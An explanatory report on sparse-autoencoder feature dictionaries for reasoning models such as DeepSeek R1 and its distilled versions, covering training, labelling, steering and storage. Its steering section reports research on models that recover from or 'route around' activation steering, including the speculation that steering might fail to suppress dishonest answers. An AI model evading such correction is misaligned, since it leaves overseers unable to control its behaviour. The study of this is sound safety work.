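# Open feature dictionaries for reasoning models and their use in safety research

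## What a feature dictionary is, and why reasoning models need their own study

A feature dictionary is a learned set of directions that researchers use to break a language model's internal state into parts a person can label. The tool comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the numbers inside a neural network produce its output. Companies and university groups have published dictionaries for a number of openly available models. In *Gemma Scope*, the paper on Google DeepMind's large public set, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) write that researchers hope to use dictionaries to detect hallucinations, explain unexpected behaviour and prevent deception by autonomous systems, but they call the technique immature. Only a few releases cover reasoning models, which write out lengthy working before they answer, and much of what researchers know about dictionaries comes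 from ordinary models.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of dictionaries from the developer of the Qwen models, covers models whose activation vectors have between 2,048 and 5,120 entries. Most public dictionaries describe the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Early layers can pass information to later ones only through this stream, so it is a natural place to look for what the model has worked out so far. *Talking Heads*, a study of two small language models, traced how some components write a feature into a narrow part of the stream and later layers read it out.

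Researchers first tried to explain single neurons, but found that many respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. A space of 2,048 dimensions can hold only 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these directions for separate concepts as long as few of the concepts occur together.

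This picture assumes that concepts correspond to directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three things people mean by it: a simple classifier can read a concept off the activation, adding a direction can change the output, and the activation as a whole is a sum of such directions. Feature dictionaries need the last of these, which is the most demanding. The hypothesis has known exceptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review that considers it well supported in many contexts, reports that some models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which no single direction captures. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the word "feature" also has no settled meaning. Lieberum and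 colleagues call the entries of a dictionary "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts the model actually uses. In this report, a feature is a dictionary entry, whether or not it matches a concept in the model.

### The sparse autoencoder

Nearly all public dictionaries come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on stored activations while the language model itself stays fixed. Write h for an activation with n entries. The encoder turns h into a list f of m feature strengths, where m is much larger than n, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation ĥ:

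f = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D f + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and σ is a function that makes every strength zero or positive, with most of them zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The dictionary approximates an activation as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of a few of these directions, and the reconstruction error is the difference, h − ĥ.

Training has to balance two aims, a small error and a short list. The oldest recipe puts both into one loss:

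L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The added term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. The penalty grows with each feature's strength, so training turns off features that contribute too little to offset it. Training also has to hold the columns of D at a fixed length, since otherwise it could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns. However, the penalty also makes useful features weaker than they should be, a bias called shrinkage.

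Two later designs avoid this. A Top-k SAE keeps the k largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Qwen-Scope* uses k = 50 and k = 100. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, keeps strengths above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Its loss replaces the L1 term with L0, the number of active features. Small changes in a threshold usually don't change that number, so they give training no useful gradient, and the training code uses an approximate one instead. JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary from token to token. Lieberum and colleagues chose it for that reason and because it gave a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and error. A variant called BatchTopK allows similar variation by setting one limit on active features for a whole batch of tokens.

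A good score on that trade-off does not show that the dictionary has found the right features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, describes a test on artificial data built from 128 known features. A Top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 and 23.4% at k = 50. Researchers can't run this test on a real language model because they don't know its true features.

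### A worked example

Take an activation with three entries, h = (−2.5, −4.5, 2.0), and a dictionary of four features with the directions

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1), d₄ = (−0.6, −0.8, 0).

This example uses the same directions for the encoder and decoder and sets both constants to zero to keep the arithmetic short. The encoder multiplies h by each direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives −2.5, −4.5, 2.0 and 5.1, where the last is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 4.5. Negative values become zero, which leaves f = (0, 0, 2.0, 5.1). The decoder computes 2.0 d₃ + 5.1 d₄ = (−3.06, −4.08, 2.0). The reconstruction error is (0.56, −0.42, 0), and its squared length is 0.49, about 1.6% of the squared length of h, which is 30.5.

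The sparsity rules treat this activation differently:

| Rule | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sparsity rule beyond dropping negatives | 2.0 | 5.1 | (−3.06, −4.08, 2.0) | 0.49 |
| L1 with λ = 1 | 1.5 | 4.6 | (−2.76, −3.68, 1.5) | 0.99 |
| Top-k with k = 1 | 0 | 5.1 | (−3.06, −4.08, 0) | 4.49 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds at 1 | 2.0 | 5.1 | (−3.06, −4.08, 2.0) | 0.49 |

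The L1 row shows shrinkage. The loss is lowest when each active strength drops by λ/2, so the error doubles even though the dictionary picked the right features. Top-k with k = 1 has to drop a feature that matters. If the next token gave (−2.5, −4.5, 0.3), top-k with k = 2 would still keep feature 3, at a strength of 0.3, while the JumpReLU threshold would remove it and add only 0.09 to the squared error.

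Real dictionaries lose far more than 1.6%. The common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured 0.23 for a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 features, about 38 of them active per token, at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, so the dictionary misses nearly a quarter of the variation in the activations. Another test replaces the original activation with the rebuilt one and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Lieberum and colleagues found that this damage is larger for the residual stream than for the outputs of single components, probably because every later layer depends on the stream.

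Published error figures also depend on which activations are excluded. Gemma Scope leaves out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. *Qwen-Scope* discards activations of extreme length but doesn't give the exact cut-off, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* had to try three cut-offs to test those dictionaries. A comparison of two releases by published error is therefore likely to be affected by differences in what they exclude.

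### From a direction to a label

Training gives each feature a direction and a number, but no name. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the feature is strongest. Shu and colleagues mention a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to phrases like "a generous and gracious man", which its discoverers labelled sycophantic praise. A dictionary can have a million entries, so researchers usually have another language model write a short description of each feature from its top passages. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) used an open library for this step, Delphi, which also scores the descriptions. Researchers can also list the words whose probability the feature raises most. Shu and colleagues cite evidence that these lists are better than the top passages at explaining what the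 model goes on to write.

A researcher who already has a behaviour in mind can skip the labels and use contrastive selection, which means running two sets of text through the model, one with the behaviour and one without, and taking the features whose average strength differs most. The result depends heavily on how the sets differ. If one contains more question marks as well as more doubt, the method will also select features that respond to question marks.

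Lamsiyah and colleagues treat every label as a hypothesis. They consider a label weak evidence if it rests only on the passages where the feature is strongest, and stronger evidence if it also predicts the feature's strength on new text, especially on near misses that a wrong label would fail to exclude. They cite a control in which experimenters applied the same automatic scoring to dictionaries for models with randomised weights, which had learned nothing, and in several settings obtained average scores similar to those for trained models. A broad feature can also have a strength of zero on a token because a more specialised feature is active in its place, so a zero does not prove that the model lacks the information.

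### Steering

Steering uses a direction to change the output. During generation, the researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activation and lets the model carry on:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it. In the worked example, α = −5.1 along d₄ turns h into (0.56, −0.42, 2.0), which removes feature 4 but keeps the reconstruction error. If the experimenter had instead deleted feature 4 from the list and passed the decoder's output to the model, the activation would have become (0, 0, 2.0), losing the error as well. Because a quarter of the variance lies outside the dictionary, this second method mixes the effect of the feature with the effect of general damage, so Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend edits that preserve the error.

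Even a clean edit may not show how a model normally reaches its answer. The same survey describes a case in which a direction changed the model's answer through a pathway that had been inactive until the experimenters intervened. A dictionary is also not always the best source of directions. In a test of steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a chosen language, a direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the version that used SAE features scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the gap cannot be attributed to the dictionary alone, but it is a good reason to include a simple baseline.

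### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in the model, but gives little information about how they got there. A transcoder uses a sparse list of features to predict the output of a layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) from its input. This lets researchers trace which earlier features feed which later ones. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied this method to language models.

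A crosscoder learns one shared list of features for several layers or several models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they called a preliminary note. A crosscoder treats two features as the same if they are active on the same text, even when their directions differ, which makes it suitable for comparing a model before and after further training. *fmxcoders* later criticized the results across layers, finding that only one or two layers effectively drive each feature of a standard crosscoder.

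### How developers make a reasoning model

To build a reasoning model, developers start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The best-documented case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with its reasoning between a pair of "think" tags and a final answer after them. Simple rules awarded points for a correct answer and for the right format, regardless of what the reasoning contained. Training then made attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

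Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. The traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore started with a few thousand readable examples, then used reinforcement learning with a bonus for keeping to one language, fine-tuned the model on selected outputs, and applied more reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, gives the size of the fine-tuning set as about 800,000 samples and describes much the same training process for the larger Qwen 3 models.

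Distillation is a cheaper way to make a reasoning model. DeepSeek took smaller models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and fine-tuned them on text that R1 had written. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) stresses that these distilled models learned by imitation, with no reinforcement learning of their own. They write traces similar to R1's and are small enough for a university group to run, so much of the research on "reasoning models" is research on distilled ones. We can't tell from the traces alone whether a distilled model also shares R1's internal mechanisms.

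### What reasoning training changes for a dictionary

The most obvious change is length. DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero up to 32,768 tokens per attempt, and later 65,536. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used 128. Low error at those lengths is weak evidence that a dictionary is reliable 20,000 tokens into a proof.

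Reasoning traces also differ from ordinary pretraining text. An SAE has a limited number of features, and training allocates them to reduce the average error on its training data. Gemma Scope and *Qwen-Scope* both trained mainly on pretraining-style text, in which writers rarely stop mid-calculation to doubt their work. Patterns that are rare in that text may not get their own features. To address this, *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) trained on OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of R1's reasoning traces, in the model's chat format. Using a single trace dataset may still hide differences within a response. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, which studied R1 itself, reported that the set of active features shifts strongly between the prompt, the trace and the final answer.

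Finally, further training alters the weights, so the same sentence produces a different activation in the reasoning model than in the base model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) isolates this change for one pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the R1-distilled model derived from it, by training a sparse network on the difference between them. A dictionary made for the base model may or may not fit the distilled model, and the only way to find out is to test it there.

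Labels are also harder to trust in reasoning models, because reasoning traces have a recognisable style. A feature that responds to "wait" might track a change of mind or just the word, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for mostly assuming that such features track reasoning.

### What a release contains, and why outsiders need one

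The main part of a release is the SAE weights, the matrices and constants in the equations above. Gemma Scope contains more than 2,000 sets of them, counting every level of sparsity. Weights are of limited use without the language model they belong to, and R1 has 671 billion parameters, more than most independent researchers can run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, added databases with the top-activating passages for every feature of its two R1 dictionaries so that people can study the features without running R1. It also published one of the training datasets. Other releases include training code, and general-purpose tools such as the sparsify repository let anyone with the hardware train a dictionary from scratch. An activation cache stores a set of activations so that later users don't have to run the model. Goodfire's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists one, though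 apparently for a robotics model.

Hosted services are the easiest to use. Neuronpedia, a public website, offers search over more than 50 million features, steering in the browser and a programming interface. Its page *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* has the dashboards for Llama Scope R1, a dictionary by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University for a distilled R1 model. But hosted services can close. Goodfire once offered its dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B through its own interface, and a February 2026 notice on *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* announces the end of that service. Downloaded files last longer but can contain mistakes. According to the card for *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the first upload of one R1 dictionary was wrong and Goodfire replaced it on 17 April, so early results may be based on the wrong file.

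Few outsiders could train feature dictionaries themselves. Training requires billions of activations, each a long vector. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes of disk to store the activations for 8 billion tokens from a single point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized model. The whole project took up about 20 pebibytes of storage and used over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

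Frontier reasoning models are larger still. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters. The compressed data took up 33 terabytes. At 100 tokens per second, the job would have taken nearly a year, so the engineers rewrote part of an inference server (the software that runs a model at high speed) and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. At that rate, ten such machines would finish the job in six hours.

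All of this requires the model's weights to be public. Anthropic and OpenAI have trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but outsiders cannot collect activations from either model.

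## Goodfire's dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, and the databases released with them

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can collect its activations. In April 2025 Goodfire released two dictionaries built from R1's activations, with code, training data and databases of example passages. Goodfire described them as the first public dictionaries for a "true reasoning model", and for any model of R1's size. The word "true" excludes Llama Scope R1, which Neuronpedia dates to February 2025, because that release covers a distilled model with 8 billion parameters.

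### What the release contains

Both dictionaries describe activations at layer 37 of R1's 61 layers, nearly the same relative depth that Goodfire chose for its earlier Llama dictionaries. A concept that R1 computes only in later layers won't appear in either dictionary, and one that it builds up over several layers may appear only in part. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire's 2024 report on an ordinary chat model, gives this limitation as a possible reason why some features steered the output reliably while others that looked very similar had little or no effect.

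Goodfire trained one R1 dictionary on R1's activations from a custom reasoning dataset and the other on activations from OpenR1-Math, a large collection of mathematical reasoning. Goodfire's Hugging Face page lists a text dataset called r1-collect, with about 27,300 rows, which is probably the custom one. The training text affects what a dictionary is useful for. In the Llama 3 work, dictionaries trained on web text had interesting features but transferred less well to chat than one trained on conversations. Goodfire suspected that many features that influence a chat model's behaviour occur on the special tokens that structure a conversation. A safety researcher who wants to study how R1 responds to everyday requests should therefore first measure the dictionary's reconstruction error on such requests.

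The faulty file that Goodfire replaced on 17 April was what it calls the "logic" SAE. This is presumably the general reasoning dictionary, since the release's only other dictionary is for mathematics. Anyone who downloaded the general dictionary in the first days may want to check whether they have the faulty version.

The example databases are in SQL format. A reader can look up a feature in them and judge whether the passages fit its label. Goodfire highlights five features from the general dictionary and reports that many others correspond to behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, in which the model abandons one approach and tries another.

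Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the passages that activate a feature most strongly allow only a weak check of its label. When Goodfire labelled its Llama 3 features, it gave the labelling model passages from the whole range of activation strengths. It then scored each label by whether a language model could use it to tell a passage that activates the feature from one that doesn't. In a harder version, the wrong answers came from the features with the most similar labels. Outsiders can't repeat these tests from the R1 databases alone, which don't show what a feature responds to at moderate strength or how often it is active on text that doesn't fit its label.

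### What happened when Goodfire steered R1

Goodfire normally starts steering at the first token of a model's response. This failed with R1, and steering worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,".

Goodfire also found attention sinks, its term for tokens with far higher average activation strength than normal, towards the end of the opening. It usually sees them at the very start of a response. Their position matters when training a dictionary, because a few very large activations can dominate the average error. Leaving out only the first token is enough for many models, but it would miss the attention sinks in R1.

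The other surprise was that strengthening some of R1's features too far made it respond as if it weren't being steered. In an ordinary model, strengthening a feature for dogs makes the output more and more about dogs until it stops making sense. With these R1 features, the steered behaviour appeared at moderate strength and disappeared at higher strength, and the output became incoherent only when the strength rose further still.

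Goodfire published two demonstrations of strengthening a feature in R1. In one, it asked "What is 1024 times 2?" and strengthened feature 22286, labelled "Division", to make R1 divide instead of multiply. In the other, it asked for the meaning of life and strengthened feature 15072, labelled "Answer Quickly", to shorten the reasoning. In both, Goodfire lists strengths up to 10 and identifies 5, 6 and 7 as the ones that worked. A researcher who tried only a low strength and a very high one could miss this narrow range and wrongly conclude that the feature has no effect.

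The demonstrations are weak evidence for a general claim about reasoning models, because each uses a single prompt and Goodfire gives no success rate over a larger set. Goodfire observed the return to normal behaviour on "some features" but didn't say how many. It wrote that it had not systematically investigated how often either effect occurs or what causes it.

### Goodfire's explanations and the later evidence

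Goodfire hypothesizes that opening phrases like "Okay, so…" were so common in R1's training that the model effectively treats them as part of the prompt. The response proper would then begin after the opening phrase, and the late attention sinks would mark its start. This hypothesis fits both observations, but Goodfire hasn't tested it against alternatives.

If Goodfire left steering on for the rest of the response in both conditions, the successful and unsuccessful runs differed only in whether it also steered the opening. Steering those few tokens must then be enough to spoil the effect on everything after them. It might damage the attention sinks that later tokens rely on, or it might push R1 away from the opening that normally starts its reasoning. Giving R1 a different opening and starting to steer at various points would show whether the familiar words matter or only their position.

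*Mid-Think* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) indirectly supports the idea that the opening has a special role. The experiments used Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. With reasoning turned off by an empty trace, the model solved 21.3% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Adding the word "Okay" after the empty trace raised this to 55.3%, compared with 71.6% in the normal reasoning mode. Later tokens also attended more to "Okay" than to the other opening tokens. In another model, whose training traces began with "We need", the attention moved to "We".

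This suggests that a common opening gets its influence from the training text, as Goodfire supposed. But Yang and colleagues changed prompts rather than steering activations, so they didn't test whether steering fails before the opening is complete. They also measured how much later tokens attend to a word, while Goodfire identified its sinks by the size of the activations. High attention and large activations often occur together, but they are different measurements.

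Goodfire proposed that R1 returns to normal behaviour under strong steering because it implicitly recognises when its internal state has become confused and corrects course. Goodfire suggested that reasoning training encourages this, because reasoning models learn to back out of approaches that aren't working. If so, steering might fail to suppress dishonest answers as models "find ways to route around modifications". That would be a serious problem for safety, but Goodfire calls this explanation a working hypothesis.

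McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test, in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, on five non-reasoning Llama and Gemma models. They asked the models to explain things while strengthening an unrelated feature on every token. In one run, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions. It started writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went on to explain probability. Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%, and there were no restarts in 7,892 control runs without steering.

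Llama 3.3 70B is not a reasoning model, so this kind of recovery can't require reasoning training. It doesn't require dictionaries either, since steering with directions computed from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of 3.6%. As with R1, the result depended on steering strength. Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, and at higher ones the output broke down into repetition. But in Goodfire's examples the steered behaviour vanished above the useful range of strengths, whereas in Llama it appeared first and the model then corrected it. McKenzie and colleagues also counted only recoveries that the model put into words.

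Their next experiment is directly relevant to Goodfire's idea of awareness. They copied the first part of the off-topic responses into new runs without steering and let the model continue. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of these runs, compared with 2% to 3% when steering stayed on. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. Reading its own off-topic text was therefore enough to make the model restart, so the result can be explained without assuming that the model monitors its internal state.

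After the restart, the model mostly stays on topic even though the steering is still on, which is harder to explain. To test whether having on-topic text in place would account for this, the team scored three kinds of continuation, all under steering. The average score was 8.7 with no preceding text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length as the correction, while the model's own corrected text scored 54.5. On-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the correction's wording or from an internal mechanism. The team also used contrastive selection to find 26 features associated with self-correction. Setting them to zero cut the number of restarts by a quarter, while removing randomly chosen features did not reduce successful recoveries.

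R1 generates far more text before its answer than Llama does, so it has many more chances to correct a mistake in its earlier text. Copying a strongly steered R1 trace into an unsteered run would show how much of the recovery comes from the text alone. Until someone runs this test, this simpler explanation is at least as likely as Goodfire's.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, report another possible case of compensation, this time in a distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters. They trained a dictionary on its layer 13 and suppressed each of the three features with the greatest total activation, but only while the model was writing its reasoning trace. When they suppressed feature 28634, the traces became longer and more repetitive, with more phrases in which the model comments on its own thinking. The team calls this compensatory over-generation. However,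 they chose the features for their high activation, so suppressing one could simply damage the model, and such damage may well lead to long, repetitive text. They also suppressed features, while Goodfire's effect came from strengthening them too much.

Goodfire has since steered a second very large reasoning model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire reports turning features up and down while the model wrote its trace, but doesn't mention either effect it saw in R1. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the original R1 experiments.

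The cost of running R1 is a likely reason. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). This saves computation, but a server still has to keep all the parameters available. At one byte each, they take 671 GB, more than eight 80 GB GPUs can hold. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) instead studies R1's reasoning in two distilled models. Goodfire's Hugging Face page also lists a dictionary for gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller open reasoning model from OpenAI, and looking for the same effects in that model could be cheaper.

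A safety team that wants to suppress a behaviour by steering should test many strengths and read the output at each one, since stronger steering may have less effect. Neither Goodfire nor McKenzie and colleagues tested steering against dishonesty or harmful content, so we don't know how often models would recover from such steering.

### How much space activations take

Steering requires a running model, because the researcher changes its activations as it generates text. Many other kinds of analysis need only a cache of saved activations. In its Llama 3 work, Goodfire followed the usual procedure of running text through the model, collecting the activations in a buffer, shuffling them and saving them to disk, then loading them to train the dictionary. The shuffling prevents a training batch from filling up with neighbouring tokens from the same conversation.

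The difficulty is size. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) confirms that DeepSeek-V3 is R1's base model, so R1 has the same dimensions. Each activation has 7,168 numbers, and there are 61 layers. At two bytes per number, a common precision, one layer takes

7,168 × 2 = 14,336 bytes per token,

and all 61 layers take 874,496 bytes. A single reasoning trace of 32,768 tokens, the limit DeepSeek first set when training R1-Zero, would fill 470 MB for one layer and 28.7 GB for the whole model. The text itself would take about 130 KB.

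| What the file holds | Bytes per token | Size for a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text, at four bytes per token | 4 | 4 GB |
| Fifty active features, with their strengths | 300 | 300 GB |
| Activations from one layer | 14,336 | 14.3 TB |
| Activations from all 61 layers | 874,496 | 874 TB |

Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking suggests that these estimates are realistic. Its compressed data came to 11 TB per billion tokens, about three quarters of the estimate for one layer of R1. Storage is still a problem with newer models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger of its two models, V4-Pro, has the same width and number of layers as R1, so the same figures apply. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 43 layers with a width of 4,096, so storing data from all of them would still take 352 TB per billion tokens. Google DeepMind needed about 110 petabytes of storage for Gemma Scope 2, which covers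 many layers of several models.

To find the passages that activate a feature, researchers also need the cache to record which token each activation came from. They can train a dictionary without that record. Keeping track of the tokens is difficult because fast inference servers combine unrelated texts into one batch and split long texts into pieces. For Kimi K2, Goodfire had to write software that sorted the activations back into their original sequences.

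Downloading such files can take longer than recomputing the activations. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 14.3 TB takes about 32 hours to download. A machine running at 14,000 tokens per second, the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 on eight GPUs, could recompute activations for a billion tokens in about 20 hours. A group with the right hardware may therefore save time by downloading 4 GB of text and running the model itself. A group without that hardware would benefit from cached activations but may lack the storage for them.

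Storing features instead of activations makes the files much smaller. Suppose a dictionary has fifty active features on each token, the lower of the two settings in *Qwen-Scope*. If each feature takes four bytes for its index and two for its strength, a token takes 300 bytes, about 1/48 the size of the full activation. The stored features are enough for contrastive selection or for counting how often a feature occurs. But they leave out the reconstruction error, so researchers can't use them to check what the dictionary missed or to train a better one.

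A database of top examples is smaller still, and its size doesn't depend on how much text its makers searched. For example, storing 20 passages of 128 tokens for each of 32,768 features takes about 0.5 GB, at six bytes per token for the text and the feature's strength. This small size largely explains why developers publish example databases more often than raw activations. But the makers choose which passages to keep, so later users can't use the database to study the rest.

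### Public caches and hosted services

Raw activations from R1 or its distilled relatives do not seem to be publicly available, and Goodfire's robotics dataset is no substitute. Even caches for small studies are large. Cheng and colleagues collected activations from 108 million tokens with reasoning and 65 million without reasoning. At R1's width, storing activations from a single layer for the larger set would take 1.5 TB. A researcher who wants reasoning-model activations therefore has to run the model on public text, such as OpenR1-Math or r1-collect.

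For the distilled Llama model, Neuronpedia has a page for each of a dictionary's 32,768 features. Each page shows an automatic label, the words whose probability the feature raises or lowers most, and passages found by searching 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. An exports section provides data in bulk. Because 128 tokens cover only the beginning of most reasoning traces, the page for a feature that becomes active thousands of tokens into a proof could be misleading.

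The labels also vary in quality. Neuronpedia describes feature 27841 of the same dictionary as "sets of letters in parentheses, or groups of letters separated by plus signs", or possibly the phrase "Association (". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote this label, which has no score for how well it predicts where the feature is active. Visitors can request another label from a different language model to quickly check whether the two agree.

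Access also depends on the model. For Qwen3.5-27B, Neuronpedia lets visitors browse features from *Qwen-Scope* but has not enabled live inference, so they can't enter their own text and see which features activate. Unless they run the model elsewhere, they can't use near-miss tests to tell whether a feature's label is accurate or merely plausible.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, keeps large open models running on shared machines. Researchers send code, the service runs it inside the model, and they get back only the activations or results they asked for. They don't have to store or download a full cache, and people without the hardware to run these models can still steer them, though only models that the service has loaded.

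Goodfire had withdrawn its demo and interface by February 2026, which has made at least one study harder to repeat. McKenzie and colleagues used the interface, called Ember, to choose their 26 self-correction features. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* explains that the dictionaries it describes powered Ember. Other researchers can rebuild the selection step from the downloadable dictionaries, but they have to write the code and run the 70-billion-parameter model themselves.

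## Finding reasoning features in a distilled R1 model

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, searched DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B for features that are active when the model hesitates, explores or checks its work. They had posted a first preprint under the same title in March 2025, with a different dictionary and different results (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025). They posted an extended version with appendices that August.

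The published dictionary uses the older L1 recipe and has 65,536 features. It covers layer 19, about 60% of the way through the model. Half of its billion training tokens came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and half from R1's traces in OpenThoughts-114k. The first preprint used 800 million tokens from the same two sources. On average, 85 features are active on a token, and the dictionary accounts for 84.2% of the variance. The extended version gives 68.5%, which would leave about 32% unexplained instead of about 16%. Training sequences were 1,024 tokens long, while the model's traces on competition problems average over 12,000.

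### Choosing the reasoning words

The method assumes that certain words mark when the model is reasoning. To find them, Galichin and colleagues compared R1's solutions with formal reference solutions to the same problems and ranked words by how much more often R1 used them. They removed words that are common in ordinary books and chose from the rest by hand, guided by linguistic research on how people talk when they explore ideas. The final ten words are "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". The team kept "but", which had failed the frequency filter, because earlier research links it to reasoning. Only the capitalised forms of "but" and "another" count.

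In the extended version, Galichin and colleagues tested whether the model needs these ten words by blocking them while it was thinking. Accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 fell from 53.3% to 20.0%, and the average trace shrank from 12,400 tokens to 9,100. When they blocked ten random words instead, accuracy averaged 48.6% over ten different sets. Because blocking the reasoning words also blocks the model's usual ways of starting a correction or a new attempt, the drop in accuracy doesn't show which features are involved.

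### How ReasonScore works

ReasonScore ranks features by how much of their activity falls near the ten words. Call the tokens near a reasoning word W, counting from two tokens before the word to three after it, and call all other tokens O. For each set, the method computes a feature's share of all feature activity:

sᵢ(W) = μᵢ(W) / Σⱼ μⱼ(W)

Here μᵢ(W) is the average strength of feature i on the tokens in W, and the sum runs over every feature in the dictionary. The share sᵢ(O) works the same way. The score is

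ReasonScoreᵢ = sᵢ(W) · Hᵢ^α − sᵢ(O), with α = 0.7.

The entropy term H measures how evenly a feature's activity is spread over the ten words:

Hᵢ = −(1 / log 10) Σᵣ pᵢ(r) log pᵢ(r)

pᵢ(r) is the feature's average strength near word r divided by the sum of those averages over all ten words. H is 1 for a feature that is equally active near all ten words and 0 for one that is active near only one. Without this term, features that detect a single word, such as "wait", could fill the top of the ranking.

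Two invented features show the effect:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Active near | all ten words equally | "wait" and "hmm" equally |
| Share of activity near reasoning words | 0.40% | 0.60% |
| Share of activity elsewhere | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| H | 1 | log 2 / log 10 = 0.301 |
| H^0.7 | 1 | 0.432 |
| ReasonScore | 0.0040 − 0.0010 = 0.0030 | 0.0026 − 0.0010 = 0.0016 |

The entropy term makes A score higher than B, although B is more active near reasoning words. Without the term, B would score 0.0050 and rank above A. A feature that is active only near "wait" can't score above zero.

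The entropy term does not guard against a feature that responds to all ten words simply as words, whether or not the model is reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* later examined this possibility. The window around each word partly addresses this problem by giving credit to features that are active just before or after the word. The first preprint had no window and scored only the words themselves.

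Galichin and colleagues computed the score on 10 million tokens of reasoning traces and kept the top 0.3%, about 200 features. This cutoff isn't a natural boundary, since the extended version shows that scores continue to fall past it. The team chose it partly because people could read through that many features.

### Checking the features by hand and with GPT-4o

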